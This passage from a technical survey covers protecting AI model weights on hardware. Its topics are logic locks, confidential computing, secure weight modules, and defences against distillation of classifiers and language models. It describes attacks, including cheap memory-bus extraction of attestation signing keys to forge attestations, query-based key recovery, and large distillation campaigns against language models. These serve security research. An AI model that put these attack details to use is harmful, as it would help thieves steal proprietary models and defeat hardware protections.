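A hash is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Someone who steals the secret for version 3 can work out those for versions 2 and 1, but not the one for version 4, so a firmware update locks the thief out. All the secrets come from one root at the top of the chain, and Shen and Qin extracted this root. Someone who has it can produce the secret for any version, including future ones.

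Changing keys wouldn't help a model lock like LLA, because comparing the old and new published weights would reveal the change.

Engels and colleagues regard shields and sensors as ways to make an attack more expensive without fixing the underlying weakness. That is true of many security measures, and the added expense may be enough to protect a camera's image classifier from a small competitor. It offers much less protection to a frontier model, whose likely attackers can afford the equipment.

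### What one extracted key is worth

Most logic locks use the same key on every chip. Breaking one chip therefore unlocks all of them, so an attacker can justify spending a lot on the attack.

The blockchain network Secret has a similar weakness. Its validating computers all store the same master key in protected areas of their processors. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted a private key from a single machine and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the entire network's confidential data.

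Giving each chip its own unlocking code, as RBNN does, doesn't fix this, because every chip still derives the same internal key. Individual codes do help against a foundry that makes extra chips, because it can't easily load the internal key into them. But Engels and colleagues argue that the foundry could get around this by altering the masks it prints the chips from so that the PUF's output is constant. All the altered chips would then accept the same code. Foundries already have tools for repairing small defects in masks, so the change would cost far less than a new set of masks.

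To limit the damage from one broken chip, the owner has to prepare the weights separately for each device, with a different key. This helps less if the weights are only obfuscated rather than encrypted, because a thief who breaks one device could then work out every other device's key by comparing their weight files. For example, if the owner swaps the earlier neuron's weights, 0.5 and −1, on device B but not on device A, a thief who breaks device A learns the true order and can see from device B's file that its key bit is 1. The same comparison works on shuffled columns, flipped signs and LLA's reordered rows.

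Good encryption doesn't have this problem, because knowing the true weights and the encrypted file doesn't reveal the key. Tessera, the bus-encryption design described earlier, gives each device its own identity key and uses a new key every time it loads a model. Naskar notes that in a real product, the device maker would have to install the identity keys securely, and the start-up process would have to check the firmware.

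Even then, a thief who fully breaks one device has its model and doesn't need to break other devices that run the same one. Separate keys mainly protect different models on other devices, such as versions customised for other customers, and future updates that the owner doesn't send to the broken device. They may also help the owner work out which device a stolen model came from.

### Protecting the whole computation

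Confidential computing isolates the entire computation instead of disguising the model. The processor runs the work in a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's operator can't look into, and encrypts that area's memory. Nvidia's version extends the protection to graphics processors. Before sending the weights, the owner asks for an attestation, a signed report stating that the hardware is genuine and listing the software it is running. The key that signs these reports is therefore as important to protect as the key that encrypts the model.

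Processors from the major manufacturers already include the technology. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all identified it as important for protecting their most capable models.

This protection can also have a fairly small effect on performance. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work with and without it on a server with eight Nvidia B200 processors.

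| Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Language model on one GPU, standard software | 35–39% |
| Language model on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Large language model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| The same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

The standard software is slow because protection makes it wait for each token to be copied back from the GPU, and it can't prepare the next step while it waits. Each command to the GPU also takes about 12 microseconds longer because it travels over an encrypted channel. A small test program that sent about 181 commands per token step ran 2.4 times slower. When the researchers recorded the whole step and sent it as one command, the slowdown fell to 4 percent. Traffic between GPUs is harder to speed up this way because encryption adds time for every byte, which explains the slowdown in training. Asad and Grunseid work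 for a company that specialises in confidential computing, and they measured speed but not security.

### Attacks on confidential computing

Chuang and colleagues attacked these systems from the memory bus. Earlier researchers had estimated that the necessary equipment would cost about $170,000. The team built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

The team exploited the fact that Intel's server processors encrypt memory without counters, so the same data at the same address always looks the same on the bus. Intel's earlier design for personal computers didn't have this weakness, but it could protect only 512 megabytes, compared with up to a terabyte now. By recognising repeated values, the team recovered the signing key from an Intel machine with all its security updates. They could then sign attestations for software running with no protection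 at all. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. A model's owner who relied on these attestations would have sent the weights to a thief. The team also extracted signing keys from software on AMD's newer Zen 5 server processors.

Intel (2025) responded that its technology is still not meant to stop physical attacks of this type, and AMD takes the same position. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel can't fix the encryption in existing processors with an update. They suggest checking that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only particular processors known to be in one. Either would help, but the owner would then have to trust the data centre's staff, which confidential computing was supposed to make unnecessary.

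The GPU's own memory is another weak point. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there, but they measure encryption overhead on the links to the processor, the command channel and the links between GPUs. Jain and colleagues report that the memory's contents are unencrypted because decrypting the weights on every pass would be too slow. Someone who probed the memory or got past the access controls could therefore read the weights.

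### A sealed module for weights

Gekker and colleagues propose a stronger boundary called the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that would store a model's weights and do all the computing with them inside. Confidential computing depends on dozens of hardware and software components, any of which might have a flaw. The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions, only a small set of commands for running the model. Each chip would have a write-once store for the weights and a separate area for inputs and results, with fixed connections between them that couldn't carry weights out. A monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations.

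Security modules for cryptographic keys already work similarly, but they contain fairly simple circuits. The weight module would need something close to a full GPU inside the sealed enclosure, along with its power supply and cooling. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 percent. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop tamper resistance that could resist a well-resourced state, and expect the complete module to take several years. They don't estimate the cost of building it. A sealed module also couldn't stop someone from using the model's answers to imitate it.

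### Whether obfuscation adds anything inside

Obfuscation might help with today's confidential computing, where the weights are readable in GPU memory, because a thief who copied that memory would still have to undo any scrambling. CloakLM's shuffled pages would slow the thief down, though probably not for long. A lock like LLA would do more if its key were built into the accelerator and never passed through the attestation process, because a forged attestation would then get the thief only the locked weights. But a thief who owned one of these accelerators could still run the model on it and use the answers to look for the key. Current GPUs lack the switches that LLA needs, so this option would also have to wait for new hardware.

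A lock would add very little inside a secure weight module. Anyone who broke in would find the key next to the weights, and the locking circuit would be one more thing for the designers to check. Masking would be more useful, because power use and electromagnetic emissions can be measured from outside the module even when data can't leave it.

Neither kind of boundary protects a chip's design from the foundry that makes it. Tan and colleagues argue that logic locking was meant to protect chips during manufacturing, and that other technologies should protect them in use. A foundry that has only the layout can't probe for a key that nobody has loaded yet. Locking is therefore most useful for chips that never go on open sale, such as some military ones, because a dishonest foundry would struggle to get a working copy.

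## Testing how well a defence works, including copying by queries

Researchers usually report how badly a locked model works with a wrong key, or how much of the key an attack recovers. An owner cares more about how good a model a thief could get and how much effort that would take. A thief with a working chip may be able to make a good copy without looking for the key.

### What a test should report

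In this invented example, three different locks protect the same camera classifier, which sorts pictures into ten classes with 95 percent accuracy. A thief has 2,000 labelled pictures, and a new network trained on those alone reaches 80 percent.

| | Lock A | Lock B | Lock C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with a random wrong key | 10% | 94% | 10% |
| Key fidelity after the best attack | 75% | 50% | 75% |
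| Best model the thief can make from the locked weights | 93% | 94% | 78% |

Lock A makes the model useless to anyone with a random key. The attack gets a quarter of the key bits wrong, but those bits hardly matter, so the thief gets almost the full model. The attack on lock B does no better than guessing the key, but the thief doesn't need it. Lock C has the same wrong-key accuracy and key fidelity as lock A, yet it defeats this thief, who would do better to train a new network than to use the locked weights.

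A test of EdgePro, the lock that fixes a few neurons at secret values, had a similar result. Chen and colleagues locked a small digit classifier by fixing neuron 29 in its fourth layer at 0.7. Accuracy was 99.2 percent with the secret and 10.7 percent without it. A simulated attacker who knew the layer tried one neuron after another and found, after 16 seconds, that setting neuron 1 to 0.5 gave 97.9 percent accuracy. Both the neuron and the value were wrong, so key fidelity was zero, but the model was usable.

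With two secret neurons, one attack took more than 13 hours and another ran out of time. The full scheme fixes 5 percent of the neurons in each layer, which would make this kind of search far slower. Chen and colleagues' claim that EdgePro resists the attack depends on the search being that slow.

Key fidelity also needs a clear definition. Karn and colleagues use two measures in their work on encrypting a circuit's gates. One divides the number of correct bits by the length of the key, and the other divides it by the number of bits the attack predicted. On one small circuit, an attack scored 100 percent on the second measure after predicting only one or two bits. The first measure can understate an attack's success because it counts unpredicted bits as wrong. An attacker can guess those and get about half right, so a score of 30 percent doesn't mean the attack did worse than guessing.

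Testers should also report how many queries, how much data and how much computing time the attacker used, and give the defence's area, power and delay overheads separately. Karn and colleagues found that gDMUX, a selector-based lock, needed 2.4 times as much extra area as their own scheme. Delay was the bigger problem, because gDMUX made the slowest path through a circuit almost six times as long on average.

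### A thief with a little data

Researchers often test a lock by training the locked model further on a small amount of data. As with the retraining tests on HPNN and NN-Lock, the result means little unless they also train a new network on the same data for comparison.

Chen and colleagues attacked EdgePro models by fine-tuning them on a tenth of the test images, for 10 or 20 passes. On the two hardest datasets, the attack reached only about a quarter of the accuracy it reached against three other locking methods. EdgePro was the most resistant of the four, but they didn't compare the result with a network trained from scratch.

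They also tried deleting the neurons that seemed least important, which might remove the secret ones. On the digit classifier, deleting 60 percent of the neurons raised accuracy from 11 to as much as 62 percent without any training. Accuracy reached at most 23 percent on CIFAR-10 photographs and 8 percent on the harder datasets. A thief could delete neurons first and then fine-tune the rest, which might work better than either method alone.

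Zhou and colleagues use clearer reference points for models fine-tuned from a public one. They let the thief use up to 1 percent of the training data, and count a theft as successful if the copy's accuracy is within five percentage points of the original's. They compare their attack's results with those of a thief who has only that data and the public model, and those of a thief who has all the true weights.

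Against published schemes for scrambling weights, the attack's copies were on average 1.45 times as accurate as those of a thief with only the public model. With the true weights, the figure would have been 1.46, so the scrambling gave almost no protection. Zhou and colleagues also ran the attack against their new scheme, without adapting the attack to it, and it did no better on average than starting from the public model.

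### Copying the chip's answers

Distillation is harder to stop. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (Grailoo, Abideen and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. The thief feeds pictures to a working chip, records its answers, and trains a new network, called the student, to give the same answers. The pictures can be unlabelled because the chip's answers serve as labels. The thief doesn't need the key or the weights, and doesn't need to open the chip.

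A lock alone can't prevent copying by queries. A customer's chip has the right key and must answer correctly, and distillation requires only correct answers. Suppose a student model trained on the camera chip's answers to 50,000 unlabelled pictures reaches 92 percent. Lock C would then protect the model only from thieves who have the weights but no working chip.

The seller of a chip is also in a weaker position than a cloud service, which can watch for suspicious customers. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes one such defence, PRADA, which raises an alarm when a series of queries looks unlike normal use. A chip seller can't monitor the queries a thief sends to a chip in their possession. A camera that classifies 30 pictures a second can label 100,000 in under an hour, and limiting how fast the chip answers would hurt honest customers too.

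Grailoo and colleagues first looked for a small group of weights they could lock to withstand distillation while keeping overhead low. They didn't find one, so they changed the chip's answers instead, a method they call poisoning the predictions.

A classifier's last layer gives each class a score *s*, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of class *i* = e^(*s*ᵢ) / (e^(*s*₁) + e^(*s*₂) + …)

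Their method, score truncation, drops the last digits of each score before this step. In this example, it drops everything after the decimal point.

| Class | Score | Probability | Truncated score | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4.3 | 64.9% | 4 | 70.5% |
| Dog | 3.6 | 32.2% | 3 | 26.0% |
| Car | 1.2 | 2.9% | 1 | 3.5% |

The chip still outputs "cat", but the student learns from distorted probabilities. Truncation can also harm honest users. If the dog's score had been 4.1, both scores would have been truncated to 4, and the chip might have given the wrong answer.

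The team tested five small classifiers trained on images of handwritten digits, clothing or house numbers. The simulated thief could query the chip with the entire dataset. Score truncation reduced the stolen copy's accuracy by at least 15 percent on every dataset, and by at least 40 percent for one of the house-number networks. The strongest setting, which cut the scores from 16 bits to 5, reduced the owner's accuracy by 1 to 7 percent. Truncation added no delay and slightly reduced the circuit's size and power use.

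If a defence lowers a classifier's accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, honest users get twice as many wrong answers.

A thief facing truncated scores could also ignore the probabilities and train on only the top class, which truncation seldom changes. When Grailoo and colleagues tried returning only the top class, the stolen copies were more accurate than under score truncation. In their truncation test, the simulated thief trained on the distorted probabilities as they were, so the 15 and 40 percent figures probably overstate the protection.

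The thief didn't need many queries either. In the simplest networks, the copy's accuracy stopped improving after 5,000 to 10,000 queries for digits, 2,000 to 5,000 for clothing, and fewer than 2,000 for house numbers.

### Copying language models

Language models face the same attack on a larger scale. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites an Anthropic report of large distillation campaigns that used many accounts and targeted reasoning, coding and software tool use.

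Jiang (2026), in *DistillGuard*, tested nine ways of altering a language model's answers to make them less useful for training. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and the student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on its answers to 10,000 prompts. Jiang measures how much of the student's performance survives a defence, and how much the defence harms the service's own answers:

distillation effectiveness = student's score with the defence / student's score without it

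distillation cost = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence / teacher's score without it)

A good defence would make both numbers low. The table gives the student's mathematics and coding scores as percentages, its conversation score out of 10, and the distillation cost for mathematics.

| Defence | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation | Cost to users in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 8.20 | – |
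| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4 | 90.2 | 8.41 | 0.08 |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6 | 93.9 | 7.63 | 0.24 |
| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 8.10 | 0.13 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 7.74 | 0.84 |

Only removing the reasoning made a large difference, and only in mathematics, where it also reduced the teacher's own score from 78.4 to 12.6 percent.

That last figure is odd, because removing the reasoning from a finished solution shouldn't make its answer wrong. The software that removed it probably also lost or damaged many of the final answers. If so, the student was partly learning from bad data. A cleaner version of this defence would then harm users less, but it might also protect less.

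The student was already a capable model, and Jiang's ten experiments don't include its scores from before distillation. Its steady coding score could mean that every defence failed, or that it learned little about coding from the teacher even without a defence. Jiang also simulated only the simplest kind of thief, who asks each question once and trains on all the answers. A more careful thief could check the answers and discard the wrong ones.

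*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) describes a defence that alters the scores the teacher model gives to possible next tokens. Student models that learned from these scores did substantially worse, even though they also trained on correct answers. The effect was smaller on multiple-choice questions. But a thief could ignore the scores and train on the text alone, just as a thief copying a classifier can keep only the top class.

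*JudgeStealer* (2026) presents an attack that copies a model's ability to grade other models' answers. It tests the attack against a defence that retrains the victim's final layer so that the victim's outputs disagree with those of a stand-in student. For the small model Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy changed by at most 0.7 percentage points, and the paper concludes that the defence had little effect on the attack.

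*Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) changes the style of the teacher's reasoning. It requires a practical defence to give honest users equally good answers, add little computation, and keep the reasoning natural to read. A convincing test of this approach would include a thief who rewrites the reasoning in an ordinary style before training on it.

### What a security proof promises

Researchers have usually judged logic locks by whether they survive the attacks known at the time. *GNNUnlock* (2020) recounts how one version of SFLL resisted every known attack until a new one, FALL, recovered its key without a working chip. When researchers tried FALL on circuits locked with different settings, it found no keys, but that didn't show that the lock was secure with those settings.

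*Towards a Formal Treatment of Logic Locking* (Beerel, Georgiou and colleagues, 2022) lists ten schemes published after the SAT attack. Other researchers had already broken five of them. Seven of the ten had no security definition, and two had flawed definitions.

A security definition specifies what the attacker has, what counts as success, and the highest acceptable probability of success. Cryptographers then try to prove that no attacker with limited resources can exceed that probability. Such a proof covers every attack within the definition's limits, including those nobody has invented yet.

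The definition of a secure lock is easy to get wrong. *Hide & Seek* (2022) gives one that researchers have used for "provably secure" locks, in which an attacker who makes *q* queries must have at most a *q*/2^α chance of rebuilding the circuit, where α sets the level of security. Beerel and colleagues point out that no lock can meet a definition of this form if it must hold for every attacker and every circuit. For example, an attacker could ignore the chip and always submit the design of an eight-bit adder. If the locked circuit is an eight-bit adder, this attacker succeeds every time.

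Another definition had the opposite problem, because a lock that leaves the circuit completely unprotected would satisfy it.

Beerel and colleagues' strongest definition, indistinguishable logic locking, works like a game:

1. Take any two circuits that agree on whatever the lock openly reveals, such as their size.
2. The designer flips a coin and locks one of them.
3. The attacker, who knows both original designs, examines the locked circuit and guesses which one it is.

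The lock is secure if no attacker with a given amount of computing time can tell the two circuits apart with a probability above ½ + δ, where δ is very small. Because one distinguishing fact is enough for an attacker to succeed, the definition also rules out partial leaks.

A universal circuit meets this definition. It can act as any circuit up to a certain size, and the key specifies which one. All locked circuits of the same size are then identical, so the attacker can only guess. Redaction uses a similar idea, although the proof doesn't automatically apply to real programmable logic.

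The drawback is size, because a universal circuit for *n* gates needs on the order of *n* log *n* gates. For a million gates, log₂ *n* is about 20, so the locked circuit would be around 20 times as large before counting other factors. The key would have roughly 20 million bits.

Beerel and colleagues prove that a lock with a shorter key can meet the definition only if it relies on a cryptographic assumption that some calculation is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. They know of no existing lock that relies on such an assumption, which suggests that no existing lock with a shorter key meets the definition.

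### Why a proven lock may not protect a model

Their other definition, simulation-secure logic locking, is slightly weaker. It requires that an attacker with the locked circuit and a working chip learn nothing they couldn't have learned from the chip's outputs and the openly revealed information.

This definition doesn't limit how much a circuit's answers reveal. If a circuit outputs 1 for a single secret 128-bit input and 0 for everything else, querying it reveals almost nothing. A neural network is close to the opposite extreme, because a computer can learn the kind of function it computes from examples. Even a lock that met this definition perfectly would leave the network open to distillation.

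A lock's security depends heavily on what the lock reveals. HPNN, for example, locks a network by flipping neurons' signs. If the owner chose the key bits at random, a locked neuron's published weights would look the same whichever sign was correct. HPNN could therefore meet even the stronger definition, provided the owner declares that it reveals everything except one sign per locked neuron. But Li and colleagues recovered all those signs by querying a working copy.

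A useful security claim must therefore state what the lock reveals and whether the rest stays secret when an attacker can make queries. For model locks, researchers have mostly tested the latter with particular attacks.

The definitions by Beerel and colleagues also apply only to circuits without memory, and they don't cover an attacker who probes the chip for its key. Beerel and colleagues consider probing a separate problem, as cryptographers do when they define secure encryption. That is reasonable, but a buyer of the chip can use probing as well as the attacks the definitions cover.

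### How researchers test in practice

Most tests in this field are small. The largest circuit that Karn and colleagues locked had 10,696 gates, whereas a systolic array with 65,536 multipliers would have more than 16 million, even at 250 gates per multiplier. Grailoo and colleagues' smallest network had about 79,000 weights. Results at this scale can be misleading. With HPNN, for example, a wrong 128-bit key ruined a small network but barely affected an 18-layer one.

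Researchers also run most attacks on model locks against software copies of the chip, which lack the noise and rounding of a real device.

Designers usually test their own schemes, so they can try only the attacks they think of, and they have little incentive to spend months breaking their own work. Their tests also tend to put tight limits on the attacks, such as two hours for each attack on LLA.

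Outsiders could do more of this testing if they had the code. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LockForge* that the share of recent logic locking papers with public code was mostly under 10 percent. Chip imaging research has a similar problem, as reviewers could reproduce the key results of only seven of 30 public sets of software or data.

LockForge uses language models to rebuild the missing programs. One model reads a paper, makes a checklist of the lock's essential features, writes the code, and runs it on test circuits. Two other models, which see the code but not the paper, score it against the checklist and answer true-or-false questions about how it works. The score is

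score = 10 × (0.4*B* + 0.3*C* + 0.2*S* + 0.1*R*) − *P*

*B*, *C* and *S* are the shares of the expected behaviour, concepts and structure that the code gets right. *R* measures whether the code runs on the paper's test circuits, and *P* is a penalty for serious omissions. A program that gets everything right except a third of the concepts earns 9 points. A penalty of 2 would reduce that to 7, below the pass mark of 8.

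Saha and colleagues applied this to ten locking schemes, most of which had no public code. All ten programs written by OpenAI's ChatGPT-5 ran successfully, compared with two by DeepSeek-V3 and none by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the four schemes with public code, ChatGPT-5's versions scored about as well as the originals.

Checking that a locked circuit works with the right key and fails with a wrong one isn't enough to show that a scheme was rebuilt correctly. When asked to rebuild a scheme called SRLL, both weaker models inserted ordinary XOR and XNOR key gates at random. A lock like that can pass the check without containing the mechanism that was supposed to make it secure. ChatGPT-5 also needed more thorough checks. Its programs scored between 2 and 6 without the checklist, and between 3 and 7 when it didn't run the code during development.

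Language models scored the code, and a high score means only that the code matches the paper's description. Saha and colleagues left attacks on the rebuilt locks to future work, so they haven't yet tested the original papers' security claims. They released the programs and locked circuits, so other researchers can try attacking the locks.
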